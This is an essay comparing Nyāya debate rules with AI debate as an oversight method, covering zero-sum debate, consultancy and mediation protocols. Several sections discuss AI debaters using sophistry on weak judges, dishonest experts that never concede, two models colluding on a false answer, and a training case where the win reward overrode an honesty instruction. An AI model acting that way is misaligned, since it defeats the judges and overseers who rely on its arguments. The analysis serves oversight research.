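# What classical Indian debate rules suggest for AI debate as an oversight method

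## What AI debate and classical Indian debate each try to do

AI debate is a method for overseeing AI systems that know more or can do more than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question, and a weaker judge, who may be a person, a panel or a less capable AI, decides who wins. Developers can use the verdict to check an answer or to train the systems that gave it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method while at OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Research on it continues with *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

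Nyāya is a school of classical Indian philosophy concerned with how people come to know things. Its founding text, the Nyāya-sūtra, dates from roughly the second or third century CE and contains detailed rules for debate, including a list of twenty-two grounds on which a debater loses. Nyāya philosophers knew that a clever speaker can win an argument without being right, a problem that designers of AI debate now face. The two literatures developed separately and few writers have compared them, so most parallels between them are inferences that no author in either literature has drawn.

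### The oversight problem

Training an AI system to do what people want requires some signal of what that is. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how hard that signal is to get. On the easiest tasks, such as labelling images, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour for the system to imitate. Other tasks are too hard for the person to do, but the person can still recognise success. Their example is a robot doing a backflip through controls that people find unintuitive.

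An answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the supervisor to notice. Another system could point it out, but the supervisor may be unable to tell whether the alleged flaw is real, so someone then has to criticise the criticism. Debate continues this process, with two systems attacking each other's statements until the remaining dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) starts from the same difficulty, that tasks can become too complicated for humans to judge directly.

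### The debate game

The simplest version runs as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The game is zero-sum, so if one debater wins with probability *p*, the other wins with probability 1 − *p*. The judge follows a plain instruction, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Debaters are rewarded for persuading the judge, so a true statement is rewarded more than a false one only to the extent that the judge, with the opponent's help, can tell them apart. The proposal therefore depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

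Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge would at first side with Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which favours Alaska until Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. It does not end when the judge feels confident, because the judge could be sure of Bali before considering the passport, or of Alaska before learning about the expedited service. A debater who switches answers midway, for example to Hawaii, loses. Irving and colleagues concede that this rule would be odd for people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they are interested in what happens after long training, when both sides should already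 be using their best arguments.

Such an exchange is short because it follows one line through a very large tree of possible points and counterpoints. If both debaters are strong, the line they pick is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn something about which of two Go masters is better from a single game between them.

The idea has an exact counterpart in complexity theory, where the judge is an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. If a lone system offers evidence *x* for its answer to question *q*, this judge can settle questions of the form ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), which ask whether some evidence passes the check. These questions make up the class NP. If an opponent can then reply with any *y*, the form becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), which asks whether some evidence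 passes whatever the opponent replies. Each further turn adds another quantifier. With polynomially many turns and optimal play on both sides, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can do this. Alice states how many primes there are below a very large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice must then split that half in the same way. This repeats until Alice and Bob disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. A range of 2ⁿ numbers takes about *n* rounds, and apart from the final test the judge only adds and subtracts.

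Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, and the results depend on optimal play. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also pointed out that, in the original framework, the honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps to win. They designed protocols in which the honest debater can win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest debater can use exponentially many.

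Dialogue systems in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so the first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels the debaters chose to reveal, one at a time. When given six random pixels instead, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters picked the six pixels and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the games. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit and won if the judge made any wrong guess, the honest debater won 74.4%. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, so the experiment shows little about verbal trickery. Still, the honest debater's win rate was 14.5 percentage points higher when the liar had to commit to a thesis. Some of that gap may come from the judge's easier task, since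 it then had only two digits to compare.

### Checking, training and consultancy

A developer can run a debate about a particular answer and act on the verdict, but Irving and colleagues mainly intended the verdict to be the reward in training. The system plays against copies of itself, as game-playing programs do, and gradually learns whatever behaviour wins. Because judging takes people's time, a model that predicts the human verdict can judge most of the games. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate.

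Sophistry that fools the judge in a one-off check leads to one wrong verdict. During training it also earns a reward, so the system will tend to use the same trick again, and it may shape answers that no opponent ever examines.

Researchers usually test whether opposition between debaters helps the judge by comparing debate with consultancy. In consultancy, a single AI argues unopposed for an answer that may be right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. If judges did as well with consultancy as with debate, the second debater would add expense without improving their decisions.

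### The Nyāya-sūtra and its commentators

Tradition attributes the Nyāya-sūtra to Gautama, also called Akṣapāda. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic in Classical Indian Philosophy* (2011) places him around the second century CE and adds that some scholars date the text's redaction to the third. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nyāya* gives about 200 CE. The work consists of aphorisms (sūtras), often little more than lists of terms, so readers depend heavily on commentators to understand them. Vātsyāyana (c. 450) wrote the earliest surviving commentary. Uddyotakara (c. 600) wrote the next and disagreed with him on several points about debate. Vācaspati Miśra (c. 900) and Udayana (c. 975) wrote later commentaries. Jayanta Bhaṭṭa (c. 875) wrote a large treatise, the Nyāyamañjarī, and a satirical play in which a young scholar travels around Kashmir starting arguments with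 a Buddhist, a Jain and a materialist.

Debate takes up all of the last of the sūtra's five books and half of the first. The opening aphorism lists sixteen topics whose understanding leads to the highest good, and the last seven are kinds of debate or faults in it. *The Pragma-Dialectics of Dispassionate Discourse* (Keating 2021) reviews the main explanations for why a work about knowledge gives debate so much room. Nicholson sees the material as left over from an older manual for competitive debaters, which later commentators found increasingly hard to reconcile with the school's other aims. Potter thought it served mainly to illustrate theories of inference. Matilal held that debate belongs naturally beside the means of knowledge. Keating allows that the older layer may exist but argues that both the sūtras and the commentaries contain a serious attempt to connect debate with the means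 of knowledge. On questions that observation will not settle and rival schools dispute, such as whether there is an eternal self, a person reaches certainty by seeing objections raised and answered.

The sūtra's account of certainty (nirṇaya) supports this. Gautama defines it as determining the truth about something, after doubt, using both the thesis and the counter-thesis. Vātsyāyana responds to the objection that the winner's arguments alone are enough by saying that doubt goes away only when one side's case stands and the other's falls. If both stand, or both fall, the doubt remains. Phanibhūṣaṇa Tarkavāgīśa, in a modern Bengali commentary abridged in Chattopadhyaya and Gangopadhyaya's translation (1967), adds that this doubt belongs to the listener, and that both debaters may be quite sure of their own views. The judge in AI debate is in much the same position as that listener, though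 the comparison is an inference.

### Fire on the hill

Nyāya authors expected a debater to lay out a proof in five members. The stock example concerns a hill with smoke rising from it.

1. Thesis: there is fire on the hill.
2. Reason: because there is smoke on the hill.
3. Example: wherever there is smoke there is fire, as in a kitchen hearth and unlike a lake.
4. Application: this hill is smoky in the same way.
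5. Conclusion: so there is fire on the hill.

The proof depends most on the example, which has to support an invariable connection between smoke and fire. It does this with a case where both are present (the hearth) and one where both are absent (the lake). The general rule, "wherever there is smoke", was added gradually. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the earliest known five-part proofs argue by plain analogy: the soul is eternal because nothing produced it, just as nothing produced space, and space is eternal. Somewhat later texts contain versions that state a universal rule, which makes them deductively valid.

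An opponent attacks such a proof by showing that the connection does not hold. Vātsyāyana gives the example of arguing that sound is eternal because it is intangible. A piece of knowledge is also intangible but does not last, so being intangible does not prove that something is eternal. Nyāya authors call a reason like this, which only appears to support its thesis, a bogus reason (hetvābhāsa), and they count five kinds.

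Gautama also required that an example be something on which experts and ordinary people agree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the purpose is to keep examples uncontroversial. The rule would also help a weak judge, though this is again an inference, because each proof would have to include something the judge can see for themselves, however learned the debaters are. Debaters in AI debate aim for something similar when they narrow a dispute to one number or one pixel. The Indian rule requires such a point in every argument from the start, while AI debate relies on the opponent to force the argument down to it.

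### The three kinds of debate

In sūtras 1.2.1 to 1.2.3, Gautama distinguishes the kinds of debate by whether each side defends a thesis and which means they may use. The aims in the table come from his commentators.

| Kind of debate | Does each side hold a thesis? | Aim | Means allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-seeking debate (vāda) | Yes | Finding out what is true | Means of knowledge, suppositional reasoning and the five-member argument, without contradicting accepted doctrine |
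| Victory-seeking debate (jalpa) | Yes | Winning | All of the above, plus quibbles, parity objections and every ground of defeat |
| Refutation-only debate (vitaṇḍā) | No; one side only attacks | Winning | The same as in victory-seeking debate |

The means of knowledge (pramāṇas) are perception, inference, analogy and testimony. In suppositional reasoning (tarka), a debater works out what would follow if a claim were true and considers whether anyone could accept that consequence. For example, if water did not quench thirst, no thirsty person should bother to drink it. A quibble (chala) is an objection that gives the opponent's words a meaning they did not have. A parity objection (jāti) counters the opponent's argument with a similar-looking one for the opposite conclusion, based on an irrelevant likeness or difference. English names for the three kinds of debate vary. "Wrangling" often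 means refutation-only debate, but some translators use "wrangle" for victory-seeking debate. Chattopadhyaya and Gangopadhyaya prefer "debating maneuver" for victory-seeking debate and "destructive criticism" for refutation-only debate.

The boundaries are less neat than the table shows. Vātsyāyana allowed a few grounds of defeat even in truth-seeking debate, where a debater may point out a bogus reason, a missing member of the proof or a superfluous one. A debater who only attacks still makes statements, but Vātsyāyana held that such a debater never undertakes to establish them as a position. Jayanta thought that attacking a thesis at least implies the opposite one.

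According to Phanibhūṣaṇa, definite rules governed both victory-seeking debate and refutation-only debate. The contestants explained their arguments to a jury, and a presiding head declared the winner based on the jury's verdict. The model case of truth-seeking debate was a conversation between teacher and pupil.

AI debate does not fit any single row of the table. This is an inference from the definitions, since neither literature classifies AI debate in these terms. The game of Irving and colleagues has a victory-seeking payoff, because both sides state an answer, each gains only by winning, and the five steps don't forbid a trick that the judge fails to notice. But its purpose is truth-seeking, because the people who set it up want the right answer. In Nyāya truth-seeking debate, the speakers themselves had this purpose. Jayanta described it as talk between people free of passion, who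 care about the truth more than about beating someone. A developer cannot count on a system under training to care about the truth in this way, but does control the rules and the reward.

The table has no row for consultancy because every kind of debate includes an opponent. The closest Indian counterpart is probably "inference for another". As Keating describes it, a person can lose a false belief by hearing someone's proof without challenging it.

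Keating also separates the question of whether bad reasoning can ever be justified in a debate that aims at truth from the question of whether such a debate must be free of rivalry. The Indian classification tends to treat these as one question. A person can reject bad reasoning and still allow rivalry, provided that both sides accept rational norms. Jayanta's play contains an example, a contest between a Buddhist and his rival before an audience, which Jayanta labels truth-seeking debate. AI debate needs to combine rivalry with good reasoning in this way, even when one of the rivals would readily break the norms.

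### Earlier attempts to join Nyāya and AI

At least two authors have applied the Nyāya classification of debate to AI. Sengupta, a professor of international relations at O.P. Jindal Global University, writes about university teaching in *Purva Paksha versus AI* (2026). He argues that the text students get from generative AI tends to resemble victory-seeking debate, because it overwhelms readers with manufactured authority, or refutation-only debate, because it can tear down a historical narrative without defending an alternative. He wants students to learn the three kinds of debate so they can tell them apart. His comparison concerns essays, and he does not propose a debate between AI systems or report any test.

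In *Pramana*, Sathish (2026) did run experiments, but only on single models working alone. He fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 20 worked logic puzzles and an 8-billion-parameter model on 55. Each solution went through six labelled stages taken from Nyāya, from the initial doubt through the five-member argument and a check for bogus reasons to a conclusion. He reports that the larger model answered all ten test puzzles correctly, though only four of its solutions followed the required format. Other figures in the paper conflict with that score. A breakdown by puzzle type adds up to four correct answers out of ten, and a comparison with the untrained model, which used shortened outputs, gives 40% both before and after training. The study is therefore weak evidence that the Nyāya format improves reasoning. It only proposes debate as future work, with a cooperative version in which agents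 would check one another's stages and a competitive version in which they would challenge one another's conclusions. Neither work tests a debate protocol, and both leave open how to protect a judge who understands less than the debaters.

### When does a trick pay?

More precisely, the question is which rules make sophistry a losing strategy before a weaker judge. Sophistry here means arguing in a way that can win whether or not the debater is right. A simple calculation, which comes from neither literature, helps show what a rule would have to achieve. Suppose a debater would win with probability *p* by arguing fairly, and with a higher probability *q* by using a trick that goes unexposed. With probability *c*, the opponent spots the trick and convinces the judge of it, and the debater loses. The trick therefore wins with probability (1 − *c*)*q*, which is higher than *p* whenever *c* is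 below 1 − *p*/*q*.

If an exposed trick loses the debate, a debater with a true answer might win 70% of the time by arguing fairly and 80% with an unexposed trick. Exposing one trick in eight would then remove the advantage of cheating. A debater with a false answer might win only 10% of the time without the trick and 40% with it, so the opponent and judge would have to expose three tricks in four. Rules against sophistry are therefore weakest at deterring the debater they are meant for, who would probably lose a fair debate anyway.

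Nyāya authors made the opponent responsible for exposing faults. Keating explains that a debater could benefit from an uncaught fault, but that failing to point it out was also a ground of defeat for the opponent. This rule only helps if someone present can recognise the missed fault. In AI debate, the judge may be unable to follow the argument containing the fault, and a judge who accepts false accusations would punish honest debaters too. A useful rule has to raise *c* for real tricks without also raising it for fair arguments.

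## The case for allowing only truth-seeking debate

One way to discourage sophistry is to make debaters lose when their tricks are exposed. Another is to remove the reward for winning. Debaters who gain nothing by winning have no reason to fool the judge, so rules against particular tricks matter much less. Some Indian philosophers wanted debate to work this way, and AI researchers have recently arrived at similar protocols from other starting points.

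The Caraka-saṃhitā, an early Indian medical treatise, shows how debaters can behave when their aim is to win. Sasaki translates its instructions to physicians on hostile debate in *Dharmakīrti’s Vādanyāya and the History of Conceptions of Debate in Indian Logic*. Under these instructions, a physician facing a weak opponent before an audience that is ignorant but friendly or neutral should speak in long sentences full of scripture, give his opponent no chance to talk and keep ridiculing him, for example with the retort "You should learn for another year". The physician chooses these tactics because the audience is ignorant, and an AI debater trained to persuade a weak judge has the same reason to look for arguments the judge cannot follow.

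According to Sudo (2021), almost all Indian schools recognised one type of debate for people free of passion and another for people who want to win. Only a minority would have allowed just the first type.

### Jayanta's rules

Jayanta allowed victory-seeking debate on special occasions, so he was not part of that minority. But he also worked out in some detail how people should argue when they want the truth, and *The Pragma-Dialectics of Dispassionate Discourse* reconstructs his account. The speakers must be dispassionate and use only sound means, which rules out quibbles and parity objections. A quibble is a fault even if the speaker honestly misunderstood the opponent, because the misunderstanding still gets in the way of settling the question.

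The debate ends when doubt is settled. Uddyotakara explained that this happens at no fixed point, since it depends on how the arguments and criticisms fare at each stage. Jayanta added that two people who are both certain at the start may begin to doubt midway, because each hears a strong argument for the other side.

Jayanta's treatment of mistakes is the least like a contest. A speaker who is briefly lost for words does not lose the debate. The other speaker must point out any accidental error, because otherwise the conclusion would not be fully justified, but the conversation then continues. Keating thinks that for Jayanta only something like abandoning one's own thesis ends the debate in defeat. Keating does not discuss a practical advantage of this rule, which is that speakers have no need to hide a slip to avoid losing, while the other speaker must still point it out.

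The debate with the Buddhist monk in Jayanta's play shows how hard the rules are to keep. Some onlookers agree to arbitrate if the debaters avoid quibbles, parity objections and grounds of defeat, and have no envy in their hearts, roughness in their words or frowns on their faces. Both debaters accept, but the hero, Saṅkarṣaṇa, then sneers at the monk and calls him a fool. The two men's companions nearly come to blows, and the arbiters eventually tell Saṅkarṣaṇa that he has talked enough, though they still decide in his favour. The arbiters could see a frown or hear an insult, but they could not check for envy, the condition about motive.

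### Teacher and pupil, or two opponents

Scholars disagree about whether this kind of debate was ever meant for real opponents. According to Keating's summary, Nicholson argues in *The shift from agonistic to non-agonistic debate in early Nyāya* (2010) that the model was a lesson in which a teacher and a student act out a debate so that the student can learn. On this reading, truth-seeking debate is unstable. The Nyāya philosophers wanted it to be free of rivalry, but they kept a few grounds of defeat because it would no longer be a debate if nobody could lose.

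*Parley reason and rejoinder* (Prets, 2003) describes a slightly wider group of participants. In the Nyāya-sūtra, teachers, students and fellow students use friendly debate to study scientific or religious knowledge. Jayanta likewise recommended it with dispassionate students and peers. Some of these friendly debates were therefore between equals.

Keating, who allows rivalry within rational norms, replies with the philosopher John Searle's point that people must cooperate on one level to fight on another. Two chess players who want to beat each other still agree on how the pieces move. The debate with the monk supports her only in part. Jayanta labels it truth-seeking, but Saṅkarṣaṇa breaks the norms he accepted and, as Keating notes, argues more like someone in a refutation-only debate.

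The dispute matters for AI debate, although neither scholar discusses that subject. If Nicholson is right, the rules were designed for a setting in which the more knowledgeable person is on the other's side, and an overseer cannot assume that. If Keating is right, the rules could also govern rivals, but only if the rivals follow them and someone can detect violations.

### Dharmakīrti against debating to win

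Buddhist philosophers objected more strongly. Vasubandhu, who lived in the fourth or fifth century, rejected the division of debate into three kinds and recognised a single form, which he called vāda. He seems to have used the word neutrally, for both good and bad debates, so he was not necessarily forbidding debaters to argue to win. Sasaki lists him only as a probable opponent of victory-seeking debate.

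In the Vādanyāya, his treatise on debate, the Buddhist logician Dharmakīrti, usually placed in the seventh century, concludes that no "debate of people with a desire to win" is reasonable. *Jainism in Buddhist Literature* suggests that he broke with older Buddhist manuals, which appear to have allowed debaters to protect the Buddhist order with quibbles and parity objections.

Several of his reasons are moral. Educated people argue to benefit others, so they should not teach boasting or humiliation, or seek profit or praise by disgracing someone. He extends this to the learned members of the assembly, who should not help debaters who behave that way, and who share the blame if they reward a trick when judging.

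His other argument, which is about knowledge, answers people who said that tricks are sometimes needed to protect the truth. If that were a good enough reason, he says, a debater might as well use fingernails, slaps, weapons or fire. These might silence an opponent, but only a correct proof, or the refutation of a faulty one, can establish anything. The argument applies to AI debate with little change, because winning through a trick gives the judge no better grounds for believing an answer, even a true one.

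Dharmakīrti redefined victory so that a proponent wins by explaining the truth to others, and an opponent wins by pointing out a real fault and so removing a misunderstanding. He also cut the grounds of defeat to two, one for each side. Sasaki gives an example that shows how much this differs from an ordinary contest. If a proponent gives a correct proof, the opponent alleges a fault that isn't there, and the proponent fails to correct the objection, nobody wins. The proof was sound, but the misunderstanding remains.

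Irving and colleagues' zero-sum game cannot end in a draw. A draw would avoid rewarding a debater for a false objection, but it would also let a dishonest debater deny victory to an honest one just by raising objections too difficult to clear up, which is easier when the judge is weak. Dharmakīrti could accept this more readily than an overseer can, because he was describing how well-educated people ought to behave.

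### Mediation in place of advocacy

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a protocol that removes the competition from debate. They based it on human mediation, in which a third party helps people settle a dispute instead of deciding who is right. The protocol uses instructions to the two AI experts in place of a separate mediator.

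1. Each expert answers a multiple-choice question independently and gives its reasons. The researchers kept only questions on which the two disagreed and exactly one was right.
2. Each expert reads the other's answer and reasoning.
3. It lists every concrete conflict between the two arguments, such as a different number or an unstated assumption, and says which side has the stronger case on each.
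4. It keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasons and rates its own confidence.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the experts agree, for at most five turns.
6. A weaker judge confirms or overrides the shared answer. If the experts still disagree, the judge decides whose reasoning is stronger.

The third step resembles Jayanta's rule that speakers must point out slips without claiming victory because of them, though this parallel is an inference. But Jayanta's debate ends when doubt is settled, while this one ends when the experts agree, even if both are still unsure.

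In the debate condition, each expert had to defend its first answer for all five rounds. Jiang and colleagues also tested double consultancy, in which the two experts argue separately and the judge reads both arguments. The expert pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, all released in 2024 or 2025. The judges were two much smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The questions came from GPQA (graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (very hard questions from more than 100 subjects). The table averages the four combinations of expert pair and judge on each benchmark.

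| Benchmark | Debate | Disagreement Resolution | Double consultancy | Stronger expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 57% | 71% | 56% | 63% |
| SuperGPQA | 52% | 66% | 59% | 69% |
| HLE | 38% | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| All three | 49% | 62% | 57% | 65% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations. Its overall accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 49.2% for debate. Most of the advantage remained when the researchers rebalanced the questions so that each expert was right about half the time.

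Debate was a weak baseline here, though. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge choosing at random would have scored 50%. The judges also did better with double consultancy than with debate, so letting the experts attack each other made the judges' decisions worse on average. An overseer who always trusted the stronger expert would have scored slightly higher than with Disagreement Resolution, but would have needed to know which expert was stronger.

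The judge contributes very little to these results. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the experts agreed on 607 questions, and the judge accepted their shared answer on 605. Jiang and colleagues call a shared wrong answer an "agreement trap". On HLE, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on a wrong answer so often that the judge ended up with the wrong answer about six times in ten, even though one expert had started with the right one.

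Their formula for accuracy shows when this arrangement is worth having. Let *T* be the share of questions on which the experts agree on the truth, *W* the share on which they agree on a wrong answer, and *D* the share on which they still disagree. If the judge picks the right side of an open disagreement with probability *q*, accuracy is about *T* + *qD*. In debate the experts never agree, so accuracy is about *q*. Since the three shares add up to one, Disagreement Resolution does better when *T*/(*T* + *W*) is greater than *q*, meaning that the experts' agreements are right more often than the judge would be. This fits their comparison using GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, in which the protocol scored 6.3 points higher than debate with the weakest judges but about three points lower with stronger ones.

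### When cooperative debaters learn faster

Jiang and colleagues used their protocol only to check answers, not to train a model. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study training mathematically in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In each round of their model, one debater, the Proposer, answers a question with 0 or 1. The Proposer and a second debater, the Responder, then exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters see the verdict but never the true answer. They know a set of ways the judge might decide, but not which one the judge uses. The measure of success is how many wrong answers the Proposer gives over *T* rounds.

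Cooperative debaters share the goal of making as few mistakes as possible, whereas opposed debaters each want verdicts in their own favour. In a cooperative debate, the Responder raises objections only to help the judge reach the right conclusion.

One example shows how cooperative and opposed debaters differ. It has one special question, on which the verdict is always true whatever the debaters say, and endless ordinary questions, whose answer is known to be 0. On each ordinary question, the Proposer has to pick one of two arguments, and if it picks the wrong one, the Responder can get the judge to say 1. Cooperative debaters need to hear the verdict on the special question only once, so they make at most one mistake, while opposed debaters can give wrong answers in half of all rounds.

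This happens because Lechner and colleagues judge opposed debaters by their worst case. If every round brings a fresh ordinary question, the Proposer can lose half its rounds on average, whatever it does. By that standard, a Proposer that keeps guessing at random on the special question is playing as well as possible, even after the first verdict has revealed the answer. If the special question then comes up every time, half its answers are wrong. But a self-interested Proposer that remembered the verdict would meet the same standard and make at most one mistake. So the theorem shows only that good worst-case play between rivals does not guarantee learning, not that rivalry prevents it.

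Another result suggests that a better reward can reduce the damage while keeping the debate competitive. A Responder facing a true and well-argued answer is bound to lose. If the designers score it on its worst-case total losses, every strategy scores equally well, including one that plays along with the Proposer. In one example, this leads to wrong answers in at least a quarter of rounds on average. Lechner and colleagues propose scoring debaters on regret instead, which for the Responder counts only the losses it could have avoided. They prove that the number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. In the same example, the expected number of wrong answers drops to at most 1.5, however many rounds there are.

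Cooperation also gives little protection against a judge who makes mistakes. If cooperative debaters would make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, then in some cases *k* wrong verdicts cause every strategy to make a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *d*. In one example, an accurate judge's verdicts point to the truth three-quarters of the time when the debaters choose arguments at random. The debaters can follow the majority of past verdicts and expect fewer than nine mistakes in total. If a third of the verdicts are corrupted and always point the wrong way, the share pointing to the truth falls to ⅔ × ¾, or one half. The verdicts then carry no information, and the debaters get half their answers wrong however long they continue.

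### If an expert is dishonest

Jayanta and Dharmakīrti both described people who already wanted the truth, but an overseer may be using debate because they doubt a model's motives. Instructing the model to cooperate doesn't guarantee that it will seek the truth, since in one training experiment the reward for winning overrode an explicit instruction to be honest.

Jiang and colleagues state that they assume experts who follow instructions and reason reliably. They add that debate and Disagreement Resolution are "similarly vulnerable" if a model is fundamentally dishonest. They did not test this, and a simple calculation suggests that Disagreement Resolution is more vulnerable than debate when only one expert is dishonest. Suppose the honest expert has the right answer, the dishonest one never concedes, and the judge accepts whatever they agree on. If the honest expert concedes with probability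 *s*, and the judge decides correctly with probability *q* when the experts still disagree, the judge reaches the truth with probability (1 − *s*)*q*. In debate the honest expert cannot concede, so the probability is *q*. With *s* at 40% and *q* at 60%, the judge is right 36% of the time under Disagreement Resolution and 60% of the time in debate. Listing the conflicts might make the remaining disagreements easier to judge, but in this example the judge would have to get every one of them right just to match debate.

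The experiments suggest how easily an expert gives in, even when nobody is trying to deceive it. The published shares of each kind of move imply that GPT-4o switched to its partner's answer in about 86% of turns when its own answer was right and about 87% when it was wrong, so it deferred almost regardless of who was right. Kimi K2 Thinking did better, switching in 27% of turns when its own answer was right and 48% when it was wrong. With a partner like GPT-4o, a confident falsehood would probably resolve a disagreement about as efficiently as the truth, although Jiang and colleagues argue that following the truth is the most efficient way for experts to do so.

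The researchers' closest test of manipulation used 126 GPQA questions. They either told one expert to flatter its partner and push for quick agreement, or selected its most persuasive messages regardless of truth. Accuracy stayed between 67% and 71%, compared with 67% without these changes. It is mildly reassuring that a manipulative style did not lower accuracy. But the expert still chose its own answer, so the test did not involve a model that knew the truth and argued against it.

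Two dishonest experts would be even harder to catch. They could immediately agree on a false answer, and the judge in these experiments almost never questioned an agreement. Debaters can also collude, but in a zero-sum game each would gain by breaking the pact, an incentive they would lose under a protocol that rewards agreement.

Lechner and colleagues exclude dishonesty by definition, because their cooperative debaters share the goal of making few mistakes. That goal would also be difficult to train into a model. The true answers are hidden in their setup, as they would be in practice, so a developer cannot count the mistakes and reward a model for avoiding them. The developer can reward only what the judge sees, and rewarding the judge's approval gives the model a motive to persuade the judge again.

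For future work, Jiang and colleagues suggest a version of their protocol with assigned positions. Researchers could instruct one expert to defend a false answer and never concede, then measure how often its honest partner keeps its own answer.

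## The case for letting debaters fight to win

A debater who promises to use only sound arguments has little protection against one who makes no such promise. Gautama allowed for this in sūtra 4.2.50 of the Nyāya-sūtra. He says that victory-seeking debate and refutation-only debate protect a person's grasp of the truth, just as thorny branches laid over seeds protect them while they sprout. "AI safety via debate," the paper that proposed AI debate, also has debaters fight to win, but for a different reason, on the expectation that the contest itself will show the judge which side is right.

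### Thorns around a seedling

The image may not have been Gautama's own. Sasaki points out that the Upāyahṛdaya, an early Buddhist manual of debate, has a similar one, in which a grower plants a thicket of thorns around mango trees to protect the fruit. Either the sūtra borrowed from the manual or both drew on an older text. The manual's author used the image to explain why he was writing about debate, and denied any interest in victory. Vātsyāyana, commenting on the next sūtra, accepted that people in a hostile debate want to win, not to learn the truth. He required only that they fight to defend knowledge, not for profit, honour or reputation.

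Vātsyāyana also said the thorns are for people who have not yet gained knowledge of the truth or got rid of their faults, but are working at it. Such a person might hold a true belief and still be unable to answer a clever objection to it, which is probably why the comparison is to a seedling.

Vācaspati described a more public emergency. Someone is attacking the Veda, the afterlife and other religious teachings with bad arguments in front of powerful listeners, out of conceit, half-learning, or a desire for money and fame. Sasaki translates these listeners as "Gods", but the Sanskrit word also means lords or rulers, and rulers on whom a population depends fit the scene better. If the defender cannot think of a proper objection, Vācaspati says, he may use victory-seeking or refutation-only debate to protect true learning. He may not use them for profit or reputation, because the compassionate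 sage who taught these methods did not mean people to deceive others for such ends.

Bhāsarvajña, another Nyāya philosopher, set a similar limit. People who seek liberation should normally avoid debates fought to win, but a dispassionate person may have to join one if a competitive opponent provokes him and he cannot avoid it. He then debates to benefit his students and even his opponent. Bhāsarvajña wrote that without the thorns, "savage animals, such as Buddhists" would eat the sprout. Sasaki thinks he took the idea of benefiting others from the Buddhist Dharmakīrti, and that Vācaspati possibly did too.

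### Defending an answer and finding one

All these arguments assume that the defender is already right. Vācaspati's debater has already made up his mind about the afterlife. He debates to keep the ruler from being misled, and a trick can do that as well as a proof can. A Buddhist at the same court could have described the scene with the roles reversed and claimed the same right to use tricks.

An overseer using AI debate is in the ruler's position, not the defender's, because the judge doesn't know the answer and relies on the verdict to supply it. A simple calculation, which comes from neither literature, shows how tricks can make that verdict less reliable. Suppose the judge picks the right side 80% of the time when both debaters argue fairly, but tricks decide half of all debates and help the right side as often as the wrong one. The judge is then right in only 50% of the debates decided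 by tricks, and in 65% of debates overall. This drop in accuracy wouldn't matter to a defender who already knew the answer, because he never meant to learn from the verdict.

Nyāya commentators disagreed about what tricks can accomplish. Vātsyāyana called tricks auxiliaries, which prove nothing on their own but can help a debater who has already given a real proof knock down objections to it. Uddyotakara replied that debaters use tricks to silence an opponent they cannot properly refute, and that silencing the opponent doesn't establish the thesis. Phanibhūṣaṇa Tarkavāgīśa sides with Vātsyāyana in his modern commentary, *Nyayadarsana* (1967), which is also the source of the three quibbles below. He cites the thorn hedge as evidence that Gautama meant tricks to give indirect support. Uddyotakara's view is safer for a judge who has to learn something from the result. It is also close to Dharmakīrti's,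 although the two belonged to rival schools.

### Three kinds of quibble

Gautama divided quibbles into three kinds, and Vātsyāyana gave an example of each together with the proper reply.

The first kind exploits an ambiguous word. A speaker says that a boy is *nava-kambala*, meaning that he has a new blanket. *Nava* can also mean "nine", so the quibbler objects that the boy has only one blanket and asks where the nine are. Vātsyāyana replies that anyone who picks one meaning of an ambiguous expression has to give a reason. The quibbler has none, and the boy's single blanket shows that the speaker didn't mean "nine".

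The second kind stretches a general remark too far. Someone praises a brahmin for behaving as a learned man should, and a listener says that such behaviour is natural in a brahmin. The quibbler answers that a degraded brahmin must behave that way too, since he is a brahmin. But the listener was offering praise, not claiming that being a brahmin causes good behaviour. Vātsyāyana compares this to saying that rice grows well in a certain field, which nobody takes to mean that it grows there without seed.

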